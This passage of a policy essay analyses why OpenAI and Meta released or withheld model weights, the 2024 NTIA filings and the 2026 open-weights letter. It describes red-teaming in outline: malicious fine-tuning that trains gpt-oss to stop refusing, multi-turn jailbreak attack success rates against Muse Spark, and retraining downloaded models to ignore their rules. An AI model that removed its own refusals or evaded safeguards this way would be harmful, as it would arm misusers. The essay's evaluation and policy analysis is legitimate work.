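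At the launch, OpenAI argued that open models lower barriers for emerging markets and for smaller organizations that can't afford proprietary ones, and said that American open models would extend "democratic AI rails". In 2020 it had cited the needs of small organizations as a reason not to release its model openly.

Both arguments were reasonable when OpenAI made them, because by 2025 a good model could run on one GPU. But that had been true since at least LLaMA in February 2023, so OpenAI could have acted two years sooner if the needs of small organizations had been driving its decisions.

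### Testing what an attacker could make

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI described the safety test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They called the method *malicious fine-tuning*. Instead of asking whether the released model would refuse a dangerous request, they played the attacker and tried to make the model as dangerous as they could:

1. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests.
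2. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good answers, while it could browse the web.
3. For hacking, they trained it in a coding environment on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.
4. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from other companies.

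The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was below the level that OpenAI classes as "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity. Gpt-oss might have slightly increased biological capabilities compared with other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a much better test for open weights than measuring refusals, because it covers the further training that publication makes possible. OpenAI used its own training methods, which probably made the test more demanding than what most attackers could do. But OpenAI also ran the test, set the threshold and judged the result itself, and someone with better training methods could get more out of the same weights years later.

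Judging a release by comparison with other open models has a drawback, because each company's release makes the next company's easier to defend. OpenAI's risk looked small partly because DeepSeek and others had already published strong models. Each stage of GPT-2's release also made the next easier to defend, but OpenAI controlled all of those stages.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss but kept GPT-5's weights private. It treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" in biology, so its safety policy and its business interests both favored selling access to the model without publishing it. The gpt-oss models fell below that threshold. OpenAI probably lost few sales by releasing them, because the larger one roughly matched o4-mini, which GPT-5 was about to replace in ChatGPT. OpenAI published more weights in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that sort content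 according to a policy the developer writes.

### Muse Spark stays closed

Meta launched Muse Spark, its first model from Wang's new laboratory, on 8 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the closed release a pivot from the company's open-source strategy. The model powered the Meta AI assistant, but only selected partners had API access. Kahn considered it even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold because of this restriction. Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions.

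Meta had declined to publish the weights on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). The evidence in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, supports this explanation better than a quick reading suggests.

Meta rates a model's risk by whether it would substantially contribute to certain threat scenarios, such as a small group with modest skills succeeding at complex biological work. Meta could not rule this out for Muse Spark, which troubleshot laboratory work substantially better than human experts. It therefore rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and "moderate or lower" after them. It rated the risks of hacking and loss of human control "moderate or lower" even before safeguards.

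Meta's safeguards depended heavily on hosting, so Muse Spark's rating after safeguards did not mean the model was safe to publish. The safeguards included refusals, a system for detecting and deterring persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' long-term behavior. None of these would reliably work on a downloaded copy, so publishing the model would have removed most of what lowered the rating.

Meta had not measured how dangerous the published weights would be, though. For this report, it assumed that users would not have access to the weights, which was sensible for a hosted product. It therefore did not test malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for its own model.

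Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tasks that would be obstacles for someone trying to build or use a weapon. A higher score means a more capable model.

| Type of task | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

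Model A did better than Muse Spark on biology and equally well on carrying out an attack. OpenAI had judged the release of gpt-oss only by the risk it would add beyond models already available. By that standard, Meta could have made a fair case for publishing Muse Spark's weights, with chemistry as the main worry. Meta chose a stricter standard, which is defensible because the availability of one dangerous model is a poor reason to release another.

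Hosting did not fully protect against misuse either. When Meta used AI attackers that adjusted their prompts over several turns, the attackers got prohibited content out of Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The main decision-makers on risk were Wang, as chief AI officer, and the director of alignment and risk, who consulted the legal and policy teams. So Wang, who was responsible for building Muse Spark, also helped decide whether it was safe enough to launch.

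### Muse Glimmer and a promise

Meta began selling access to Muse Spark in July 2026, according to a New York Times article that the Oman Observer reprinted as *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026). That month, Chinese start-ups released open models that seemed to threaten the American lead. On 10 August, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face (2026) described it as a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta had distilled from Muse and released under Apache 2.0, the licence OpenAI had used. It could run on a computer with one graphics card.

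Glimmer was Meta's least restricted release in this series, since the Llama licences all had special conditions. It was also small, with less than a tenth of the parameters of the largest Llama 3.1 model.

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay published the same day, Zuckerberg argued that the main danger of AI is too much power in too few hands. He wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, an updated version that Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, described as Meta's most advanced model on the market. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, the weights would be released "in coming weeks".

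Safety does not obviously explain the change. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that one of Meta's models had hacked another company days before the essay, which would normally be a reason to wait. Zuckerberg argued in the essay that widely available models also help defenders, and cited Hugging Face's use of open models after its break-in. That benefit is real, but it also existed in April, when Meta kept Muse Spark closed.

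Nolan suggested commercial motives, including regaining momentum against OpenAI and Anthropic, standing out from companies that keep their best models closed, and having a political argument for government support. The pressure from Chinese models fits this account, and OpenAI similarly changed course days after R1's release.

### What the board can decide

Zuckerberg also wrote that it was not in his own, Meta's or the world's interest for anyone to be the "sole decision-maker" on how companies deploy superintelligence. Meta would therefore begin letting its independent board of directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He encouraged other laboratories to do something similar.

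This goes further than the April arrangement, in which Meta's executives set the risk rating themselves. It is also a small step towards democratizing governance in Seger and colleagues' sense, because at least one body outside management can object.

The board's review is limited mostly because directors answer to shareholders, and Zuckerberg, who acknowledged that Meta is "founder-controlled", holds most of the votes that elect them. He did not say whether the board could stop a release that failed the criteria, or whether its review would come before the launch. The criteria also concern safety, so the board could approve them and still have no say in whether a safe model should be open.

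Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* already contained a form of these criteria. It defined thresholds by how much a model would contribute to a threat scenario that could end in catastrophe. Meta said the standards applied equally to open, API and closed releases. Applying them equally is harder than it sounds, because the same threshold can require very different evidence for a hosted model and a downloadable one.

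### Muse Spark 1.2 arrives

Meta kept its promise, though later than "coming weeks" suggested. In early September it released Muse Spark 1.3 without saying whether it would publish that model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 12 October it launched a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. Three days later, more than nine weeks after the promise, it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. This is Muse Spark 1.2 under a new name, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows.

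In August, Meta promised to give away its best model. By October, it had two models better than the one it gave away.

Meta's release was still substantial. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters. The model uses only 42 billion of them at a time, but the computer has to hold them all in memory. Meta worked with Apple so that two Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each could run the model together, and it presented this as the freedom to run advanced AI "including at home". Few homes have a terabyte of memory, but a small company or a university department could afford it, and several hosting firms offered the model from the first day.

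In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) ranked Muse Spark Open behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which came out months earlier. He counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that would have been ahead of the best Western one without that week's releases. Meta's best safety argument is therefore that an attacker could already download a stronger model, but Meta did not use this argument in its announcement.

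It said instead that it had given the model extra safety training because the weights were open, and that the model met the thresholds for release. Lambert estimated that this training lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by only about one point. In the model card, the company recommended that developers add their own guardrails.

The thresholds are hard to reconcile with the April finding that Muse Spark was "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards. Version 1.2 was presumably at least as capable. Refusals were the only safeguard that could be released with the weights, and a determined user could train the model to stop refusing. Meta may have tested a model altered in this way and found that it was not dangerous enough to matter, but it did not mention such a test in the announcement. It promised the full evaluation report "soon", so people could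 download the model before the report was available. OpenAI, by contrast, published its malicious fine-tuning results on the day it released gpt-oss. Meta did not mention the board in the announcement either, so outsiders could not tell from it whether the new review had taken place.

### The licence on the open model

Glimmer's successor, Muse Spark Open, came with many more conditions. According to Lambert, its licence requires products built on the model to display "Built with Muse". A company that earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model in a product. The licence also includes a list of acceptable uses, and its conditions cover the model's outputs and anything people derive from the model. Companies may use the model internally for research and other work.

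The revenue limit, which comes to $240 million a year, affects far more companies than the 700-million-user limit in Llama 2's licence. Many mid-sized firms exceed it, and it applies to supermarket chains as well as rival laboratories. Lambert explained that other developers of open models also use such limits to get a share of the revenue when hosting companies resell access. Meta had started selling access itself three months earlier, so it now had sales to protect.

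The clause on outputs fits poorly with Zuckerberg's August essay, in which he defended distillation as learning "from anything you can observe". The licence leaves it unclear whether a developer can safely use Muse Spark Open's answers to train another model. Lambert expected many developers to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, suggested a legal motive. The European Union's AI Act exempts free and open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, so a company gains from opening its weaker models and keeping its strongest closed. The exemption may have helped Glimmer, but it does not explain Muse Spark Open well, because that model's revenue limit and list of permitted uses make it hard to call free and open.

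### Which reasons changed

The table below compares the reasons for each decision. The commercial reasons come mostly from reporting and circumstantial evidence, because companies rarely state them.

| Decision | Democratic reason | Safety reason | Commercial reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-3's weights (2020) | Small firms can rent what they can't run | It can stop misuse | Sales pay for research |
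| Meta becomes cautious about open release (July 2025) | Superintelligence for everyone, through Meta's products | Superintelligence brings new risks | Llama 4 had failed, and spending was rising |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss (August 2025) | Small organizations can run it themselves | Hostile training left it below the "High" level | DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead |
| Meta keeps Muse Spark closed (April 2026) | The aim of the 2025 letter | High chemical and biological risk without safeguards | Meta was trying to catch up, and soon sold access |
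| Meta releases Glimmer and promises version 1.2 (August 2026) | Power should not be in a few hands | Wide access helps defenders | Chinese open models were gaining users |
| Meta opens version 1.2 and keeps Wonder closed (October 2026) | Freedom to run AI at home | Extra training, thresholds met | Its best model stays exclusive, and large firms need a separate deal |

Meta's democratic justification hardly changed. Zuckerberg wrote about putting power in people's hands in July 2025 and again in August 2026, and Meta released a closed model in between. That justification alone therefore can't explain why Meta's decision changed.

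Meta may still have kept one aim and responded to new facts, but the facts that changed were mostly commercial. Between April and October, Meta started selling access, Chinese competitors published stronger open models, and Wonder replaced Muse Spark at the top of Meta's range. The evidence on safety also changed, because those Chinese models reduced what an attacker could gain from Meta's. But this was a result of the competition, and Meta did not give it as its reason in October.

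OpenAI's democratic argument did change to fit its decision, from saying in 2020 that small organizations needed an API to saying in 2025 that they needed weights. Its safety argument changed less. In both years OpenAI said that it could not take back released weights, and in 2025 it tested the possible consequences of releasing them. The three-week delay in July is the best evidence from either company that safety concerns themselves affected a release decision, since OpenAI was under pressure to answer DeepSeek and had already announced a launch date. But the delay was short, and the test results supported the release OpenAI already wanted.

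Safety and business motives are hard to separate because they never strongly conflicted over a company's best model. Wang told reporters in October that Meta would generally not open its most powerful models because of "both safety and capabilities", according to Constantin. "Capabilities" could mean that stronger models are more dangerous or that they are worth more to Meta, and both are true.

Constantin thought this was nearly the opposite of what Zuckerberg had said five weeks before, when he called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train advanced models and not release them. The comparison is a little unfair, because Zuckerberg was talking about companies that keep a model to themselves, and Meta did launch Wonder, although without its weights. But Zuckerberg's objection to a few companies holding the best AI still applies to Wonder, because everyone who uses it depends on Meta.

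Wang's rule explains the two companies' open releases since August 2025 better than anything either company said about democracy. Both published the weights of models that were behind their best closed ones, and kept the weights of GPT-5 and Muse Wonder private. No company can take the open models away from people who downloaded them, but under this rule those models will usually be weaker than the closed ones the companies offer.

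## Whether open weights spread power: company filings and the letter of July 2026

Companies have twice told the US government in writing that open weights spread power. In March 2024 they sent separate filings to the NTIA, which was studying the subject for President Biden, and in July 2026 a large group signed an open letter to policymakers. Several companies did both, so readers can compare what they said before and after Washington began to consider restrictions.

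### What companies told the NTIA in 2024

An executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" whose weights anyone can get. It defined dual-use foundation models as those that have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The consultation received 332 comments, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

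The large companies all argued in terms of *marginal risk*, the danger that open weights add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools. Meta (2024), for example, argued that open models add little phishing risk because criminals wrote convincing fake emails long before language models existed, and that language models are also good at detecting such emails.

The companies also agreed that open weights widen access. Meta put this most strongly, writing that "Open source democratizes access to the benefits of AI" and creates opportunities for everyone, "not just a small handful of Big Tech companies", a group that includes Meta. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) reports that outside developers had adapted its Gemma models to 15 Indian languages. Google had released the weights in two sizes, 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, which run on a developer's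 laptop. This is good evidence of wider access, but the government was mainly asking about much larger models, and Gemma was too small to count as a dual-use foundation model under the executive order.

Hugging Face (2024) pointed out that available weights are not accessible to people without the computing power or skill to run them, and that a hosted API with enough computing power can reach far more people, whether or not the weights are public. This was a concession against its own interest, because Hugging Face runs the most widely used site for sharing open models.

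Meta's argument about the concentration of power was more careful than its slogan suggests. It said open models set a "floor" for competition. If anyone can download a decent model, no company can charge a high price for the abilities that model already has. A company can still charge a lot for abilities above the floor, so how much open weights limit market power depends on how high the floor is.

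The other companies said less about power. OpenAI wanted to protect many developers' ability to innovate. Stability AI asked for rules that would support both large firms with closed products and everyday developers, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was blunter, telling the NTIA to be wary of claims about the risks of open models, especially from AI companies that wanted protection from competition. Anthropic does not appear in the Initiative's list, which covers only some of the comments.

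### Where the filings disagreed about risk

Google gave six reasons why a model becomes riskier when its weights are public:

1. Nobody can revoke access afterwards.
2. Bad actors can train the model for malicious purposes, whatever the licence says.
3. An attacker can tamper with an open project, and the flaw then passes to everyone who builds on it.
4. The developer has no central place to filter answers or correct faults.
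5. New abilities may emerge only after release.
6. Models that are each fairly harmless may do harm in combination.

Google thought the benefits of many open models still clearly outweighed these risks. But it expected some future models to deserve a "strong presumption" against release, for example because they could speed up the development of hacking tools. It suggested that developers might have to offer their most capable models through an API for a long period without a major safety incident before releasing the weights. It also wrote that governments and civil society should help set the thresholds.

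Microsoft (2024) also worried that developers can't take back weights once they release them, and suggested releasing models in phases. It thought a model able to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons might be so dangerous that it would hardly matter how widely the developer shared it. In that case, the government could require a licence for the model or for the computers running it, or restrict exports.

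OpenAI wanted developers to test for catastrophic risks in any model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, whether they planned to publish its weights or sell access to it. It would exempt cheaper models, because the tests could use up much of a small developer's budget. For an open-weight model, it wanted the tests to cover what a malicious person could achieve by training the model further, and it ran that kind of test on gpt-oss a year later.

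Meta argued that openness generally reduces risk, because more people look for faults. It said closed models create "an illusion of security", since someone can leak or steal their weights. Still, it admitted that a developer can't send fixes to an open model as it can to ordinary software.

Meta did not promise to publish every model. It had given only a small group of researchers access to Audiobox, an audio generator that could imitate people's voices, and had withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. In 2024 it also warned the government that publishing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all", given estimates that training would soon cost more than $1 billion. Bloomberg Law nevertheless called the closed release of Muse Spark in 2026 a pivot.

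The filings also describe how people who gain power from open weights gain liability. Google wrote that because developers can't check what people do with an open model, the organization closest to the final use should usually be responsible for harm. Microsoft similarly wrote that whoever downloads a model's weights takes on the risks and obligations of using it, while a hosting company shares them. A hospital that adapts an open model can change whatever it likes, but it may also have to answer for the result. This rule is reasonable, since the hospital makes the choices, but it also reduces the liability of the company that publishes the weights.

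### What the NTIA decided

The NTIA (2024) considered whether to restrict, promote or monitor open weights, and chose monitoring in a report published on 30 July 2024. It judged the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

The agency accepted much of the case that open weights spread power. It wrote that they "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers", let people with fewer resources take part in research, and allow users to keep their data private. It also said the government should watch for danger by collecting evidence through research and, if appropriate, compulsory audits. Officials would then judge that evidence against agreed thresholds and act on it, which could mean restricting access to some models.

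The NTIA recognized a weakness in this plan. Evidence that a model is dangerous may arrive only after a developer has built or released it, and nobody can recall published weights. The agency's best remedy was to measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, the government has that long to decide whether to let anyone publish a model with the same ability. The NTIA cited an estimate from the Center for AI Policy that the delay was about 1.5 years, which would be useful warning.

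### The letter

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivaled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reported that the announcement rattled investors and that policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models through distillation.

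On 24 July, a week after the Kimi release, 25 companies and groups signed an open letter that Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, and the other first signatories included Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Palantir, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. The letter does not mention China or Moonshot. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read it as a response to any government instinct to limit open models over safety, and thought that worry was reasonable after the Fable 5 shutdown in June.

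OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign the letter at first. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, observed that these leading sellers of closed models would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, but Anthropic did not. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft's updated copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), gives a total of more than 270 on 3 August.

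The signatories asked policymakers to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation as a widely used technique, but accepted targeted legal action against unlawful copying. The letter did not commit signatories to publishing anything, so OpenAI, Google and Meta could support open weights in it while keeping their best models closed.

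Many of the companies that signed the letter had also sent filings to the NTIA. The table below lists five of them, each of which had accepted some limit on open weights.

| Company | A limit it accepted in 2024 | When it signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Keeping some models closed, for safety or business reasons | First day |
| Microsoft | Possible licences for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction | First day |
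| Hugging Face | Moderation of models built to cause harm | First day |
| Google | A strong presumption against opening some future models | Within days |
| OpenAI | Safety tests for the most expensive models, open or closed | Within days |

The letter is therefore a little less radical than it sounds. It objects to premature restrictions, and most of the companies in the table had already described when a restriction would not be premature.

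The main argument runs as follows:

1. Open weights widen access, because organizations can build on an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices.
2. They strengthen competition among the makers of models, chips, cloud services and applications, which keeps the gains from AI from concentrating.
3. They give customers control over their data, their choice of supplier and whatever they build.
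4. They make AI safer, because more people can find and fix faults, and defenders need models as good as the attackers'.
5. Governments should therefore support open weights and not prohibit them.

This conclusion depends most on the safety claim. A government that restricts open weights will probably do so because it thinks they are dangerous, and wider access does not address that worry if the weights are a weapon. The signatories conceded that the risks were "real and distinct", that developers lose control of published weights, and that modified copies are hard to trace.

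### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted most of this in a reply that the company published on 27 July. He agreed that open weights expand access, strengthen competition "at least for some use cases" and give customers more control. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. But he did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

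Amodei argued partly against a stronger claim than the signatories had made. They wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", which allows for exceptions. But they wrote without qualification that open models broaden defence.

Amodei also said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. Officials were reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open models. He argued that this would not address the danger, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks.

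Besides chip controls and action against large-scale distillation, Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment problems, and less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. OpenAI had proposed something similar in 2024, but it wrote that developers *should* test, while Amodei wanted to require them to.

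Even a neutral test could restrict open weights much more than closed models. A company that hosts a dangerous model can pass by monitoring users and blocking some answers, which a company that publishes the weights can't do. Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" only without its safeguards, so a regulator could fairly approve a model like it as a service and reject it as a download.

Amodei is therefore consistent in supporting testing while opposing a ban on all open-weight models. He also thought new training methods might make open models safer. But for a company that wants to publish the most capable models, mandatory testing might work much like a ban on them.

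### What each side stood to gain

Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who runs a model, and Shepard notes that wider use of open models could raise those sales. Microsoft rents out computers that customers can use to run open models. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, had told the NTIA that a growing number of them were building on open models. Open weights give the many software companies that signed a cheap input and more bargaining power with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

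Anthropic sells access to closed models, and good free alternatives limit what it can charge. Axios reported that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". His opposition to the ban is some evidence for that. But the measures he supported would also help Anthropic, since it already tests its models and forbids customers to train competing models on its models' answers.

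Commercial interest does not fully explain who signed. OpenAI and Google signed even though, like Anthropic, they sell closed models. Signing was easy for them because both already published the weights of some smaller models, and signing required nothing more. The signatories and Anthropic therefore had similar reasons to be biased, so the better test is whether their claims are true.

### Who can run a large open model

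The larger Gemma model of 2024 takes up about 7 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, small enough to fit on a laptop. Muse Spark Open takes up more than a hundred times as much.

Most people who want to use a model of that size have to rent it from a hosting company, and they depend on that company much as customers of a closed model depend on its maker. But if the host raises its prices or closes their account, they can look for another host with the same model, while a closed model is available only where its maker allows.

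The NTIA observed that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, where legal measures such as takedown requests can be more effective. A small open model on a laptop is almost impossible to control, and ordinary people can fully own it. A very large one gives individuals much less independence and leaves a government somewhat more control over how most people use it, though an attacker with enough money can still run a copy in private.

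The letter is mostly about organizations, and its claim about access is right for them. The NTIA explained that adapting an existing model takes far less knowledge and computing power than training a new one, and expected the difference to keep growing. A university that could never train a model like Muse Spark Open can adapt one to its own research. Individuals mostly get AI through free chatbots, so public weights make little difference to them.

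### How far open models trail closed ones

Competition depends on how good the free alternative is. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and Hugging Face named BLOOM and Meta's OPT, both from 2022, as its open counterparts, a delay of about two years. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy estimated the delay at 1.5 years.

The delay is now much shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI estimated a delay of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

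These estimates use different measures, so the size of the change is uncertain, but its direction is clear. Raschka's comparison also covers only closed models that the public can use. The real delay could be longer, because companies reserve some models for selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

A three-month delay before open models catch up greatly strengthens Meta's argument about a floor. If a company charges too much for something its model does today, customers can get roughly the same from an open model three months later. No company can keep a monopoly for long on writing, translation or most programming. But Anthropic was probably right to limit its agreement to some uses, because a six-month lead can matter a great deal when an ability is valuable to whoever has it first, as with finding flaws in other people's software.

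Customers of open models also depend on a small number of companies to publish the next one. Someone who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can use it forever but can't produce its successor, and their copy loses much of its competitive value within a year or so if no one publishes a better model. Meta's filing shows that a company may stop publishing when it no longer suits its business. So open weights give people a lasting share in the current generation of AI and a less certain one in later generations. One company's decision to stop matters less, though, when others, many of them Chinese, keep publishing.

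The letter also promises competition among chip makers and cloud companies, and the case for that is weaker. A model that anyone can host does let a small cloud company compete with Azure, but every copy needs chips, whoever hosts it. If open weights make models cheap and plentiful, some of the profit, and probably some of the power, will move from the companies that train models to those that supply chips and data centers. Nvidia and Microsoft, which led the letter, are among the biggest of these suppliers.

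*Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (Brookings, 2026) still makes a fair case for the letter's general conclusion. It argues that a market with only a handful of closed providers would concentrate too much power, and that those providers could influence regulators to keep newcomers out. Open weights do not remove that danger, but they give newcomers a model to build on.

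### What customers control

The letter's strongest claim is about control, and Anthropic accepted it without qualification. A company that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its data to anyone. Meta cited medical models such as Meditron, which hospitals can run locally to keep patients' records in-house. Brookings added that a vehicle or rescue drone can't always wait for an answer from a distant data center, or risk losing its connection to one.

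A company that runs an open model on its own computers also can't lose access to it overnight, as users of Fable 5 did in June 2026. Microsoft had already listed reliance on the provider for availability as a risk of hosted access in 2024.

Customers' control is incomplete, because licences such as Muse Spark Open's still restrict large businesses. Only the customers have this control, as the letter says, and not the people they use the model on.

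### Attackers and defenders

The safety claim contains several arguments, which are not equally good.

The signatories say that outsiders who can examine a model will find its faults. This is true, as Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 2 showed. Researchers found ways to make it remember false information, and Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant. But existing copies of BlenderBot 2 still had the fault. Google pointed out that the maker of a hosted model can find and repair such flaws more easily.

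They also say that closed models are not inherently safe, since attackers can break into them or misuse them. This is right too, as state-linked hackers showed when they used GPT-4. But it is a weak argument for publishing weights, because publication guarantees that attackers can get weights that might otherwise never have leaked.

The best argument for open weights is that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face's investigators first tried two closed models, Claude Opus and Fable. Brookings quotes them as saying they turned to GLM-5.2 because the closed models' safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". Tiered access could have solved this problem if the investigators had already been on Anthropic's list of trusted defenders, but people rarely know in advance that they will need such access.

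Cybersecurity may be a field where wide access to models helps defenders. Attackers and defenders can use the same model to look for the same flaws, and a flaw is no longer useful to attackers once defenders install a fix. But if fixes take months to reach ordinary businesses, attackers can win even without a better model.

Anthropic took its example from biology. Amodei worried that capable models might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with materials that are easy to get. Defenders would have to develop, make and distribute vaccines, which he said would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. If an attacker needs only weeks, defenders with an equally good model would still be at a disadvantage.

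The signatories did not discuss biology, and Amodei did not dispute that defenders at Hugging Face had needed an open model, so both sides could be right about their own examples. They disagree over whether a government should treat all open-weight models alike, and the evidence suggests that it shouldn't. Microsoft had reached a similar view in 2024, when it singled out models that could help with weapons of mass destruction.

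Amodei's concern is plausible. One of the open models that Meta compared with Muse Spark did better than it on biological tasks. If Meta was right to call Muse Spark high risk without safeguards, a model with a similar level of risk may already be available to download. However, knowing how to make a pathogen is not the same as making one, and Meta and OpenAI found little added danger when they tested Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss.

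This is also a problem for Amodei. If open models catch up with closed ones in three to seven months, a company that withholds a dangerous model gives everyone else only that long to prepare. That may be enough time to fix many software flaws, but it is far too short to prepare for a pandemic. Mandatory testing in the United States would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, and Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. He thought limited cooperation against biological weapons was possible because it is in China's interest too. Without such cooperation, American testing would mostly delay the danger.

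The signatories preferred protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wanted test results before release. Waiting for evidence of harm is sensible for most software, because the maker can correct a mistake, but a model can't be corrected once its weights are published. This makes the case for testing first much stronger, at least for the few abilities that could be used to kill large numbers of people. Testing every open model so strictly would burden small developers for very little benefit, as OpenAI pointed out in 2024 and Amodei accepted.

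### Who decides

In Seger and colleagues' terms, publishing weights mainly democratizes development and does least to democratize governance. As Shevlane had argued, it even hinders later collective decisions, because neither a parliament nor a vote by people who fear the model's effects can reverse the release.

The company filings are an exception, because in 2024 the decision was not entirely up to companies. An elected president ordered a consultation, anyone could comment, and a public agency weighed the answers and chose not to restrict open weights. Meta published Llama 3.1 a week before the agency announced its conclusion, so Meta could not have relied on it for that release. Companies that released models afterwards still made that choice alone, but within a policy that had some democratic backing. That backing is a better reason to call open weights democratic than the number of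 downloads. It was limited, though, because most people never comment on a federal consultation, and companies with policy staff usually do.

In 2026, the signatories asked the government not to restrict open weights too early, and Amodei asked it to require tests. Both requests leave open how to decide when a model is too risky to publish. Google wrote in 2024 that there was no agreed way to tell, and that society had to work out the answer collectively. Neither the letter nor Anthropic's reply proposes who should set the standard for passing the tests, or how people outside the companies and the government could influence it.

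## Public input into the rules models follow

Since 2023, companies have asked the public how a model should behave once it is in use, a narrower question than whether to publish it. This third meaning of "democratizing AI" relies on *participatory input*, which means surveys, votes or discussions in which members of the public help write the rules a model follows.

Models need rules because developers train them to prefer some answers over others, and someone has to choose which. In the most common method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, hired workers compare pairs of answers and the model learns from their choices. In Anthropic's alternative, *Constitutional AI*, another AI model makes many of the comparisons by applying written principles, which the company calls a constitution. OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, defines how the company wants its models to behave, according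 to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

Written rules make public input easier. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), people can understand and debate a constitution more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. But the rules are harder to enforce on a downloaded model than on a hosted one, because users can train a downloaded model to ignore them.

### OpenAI's ten grants

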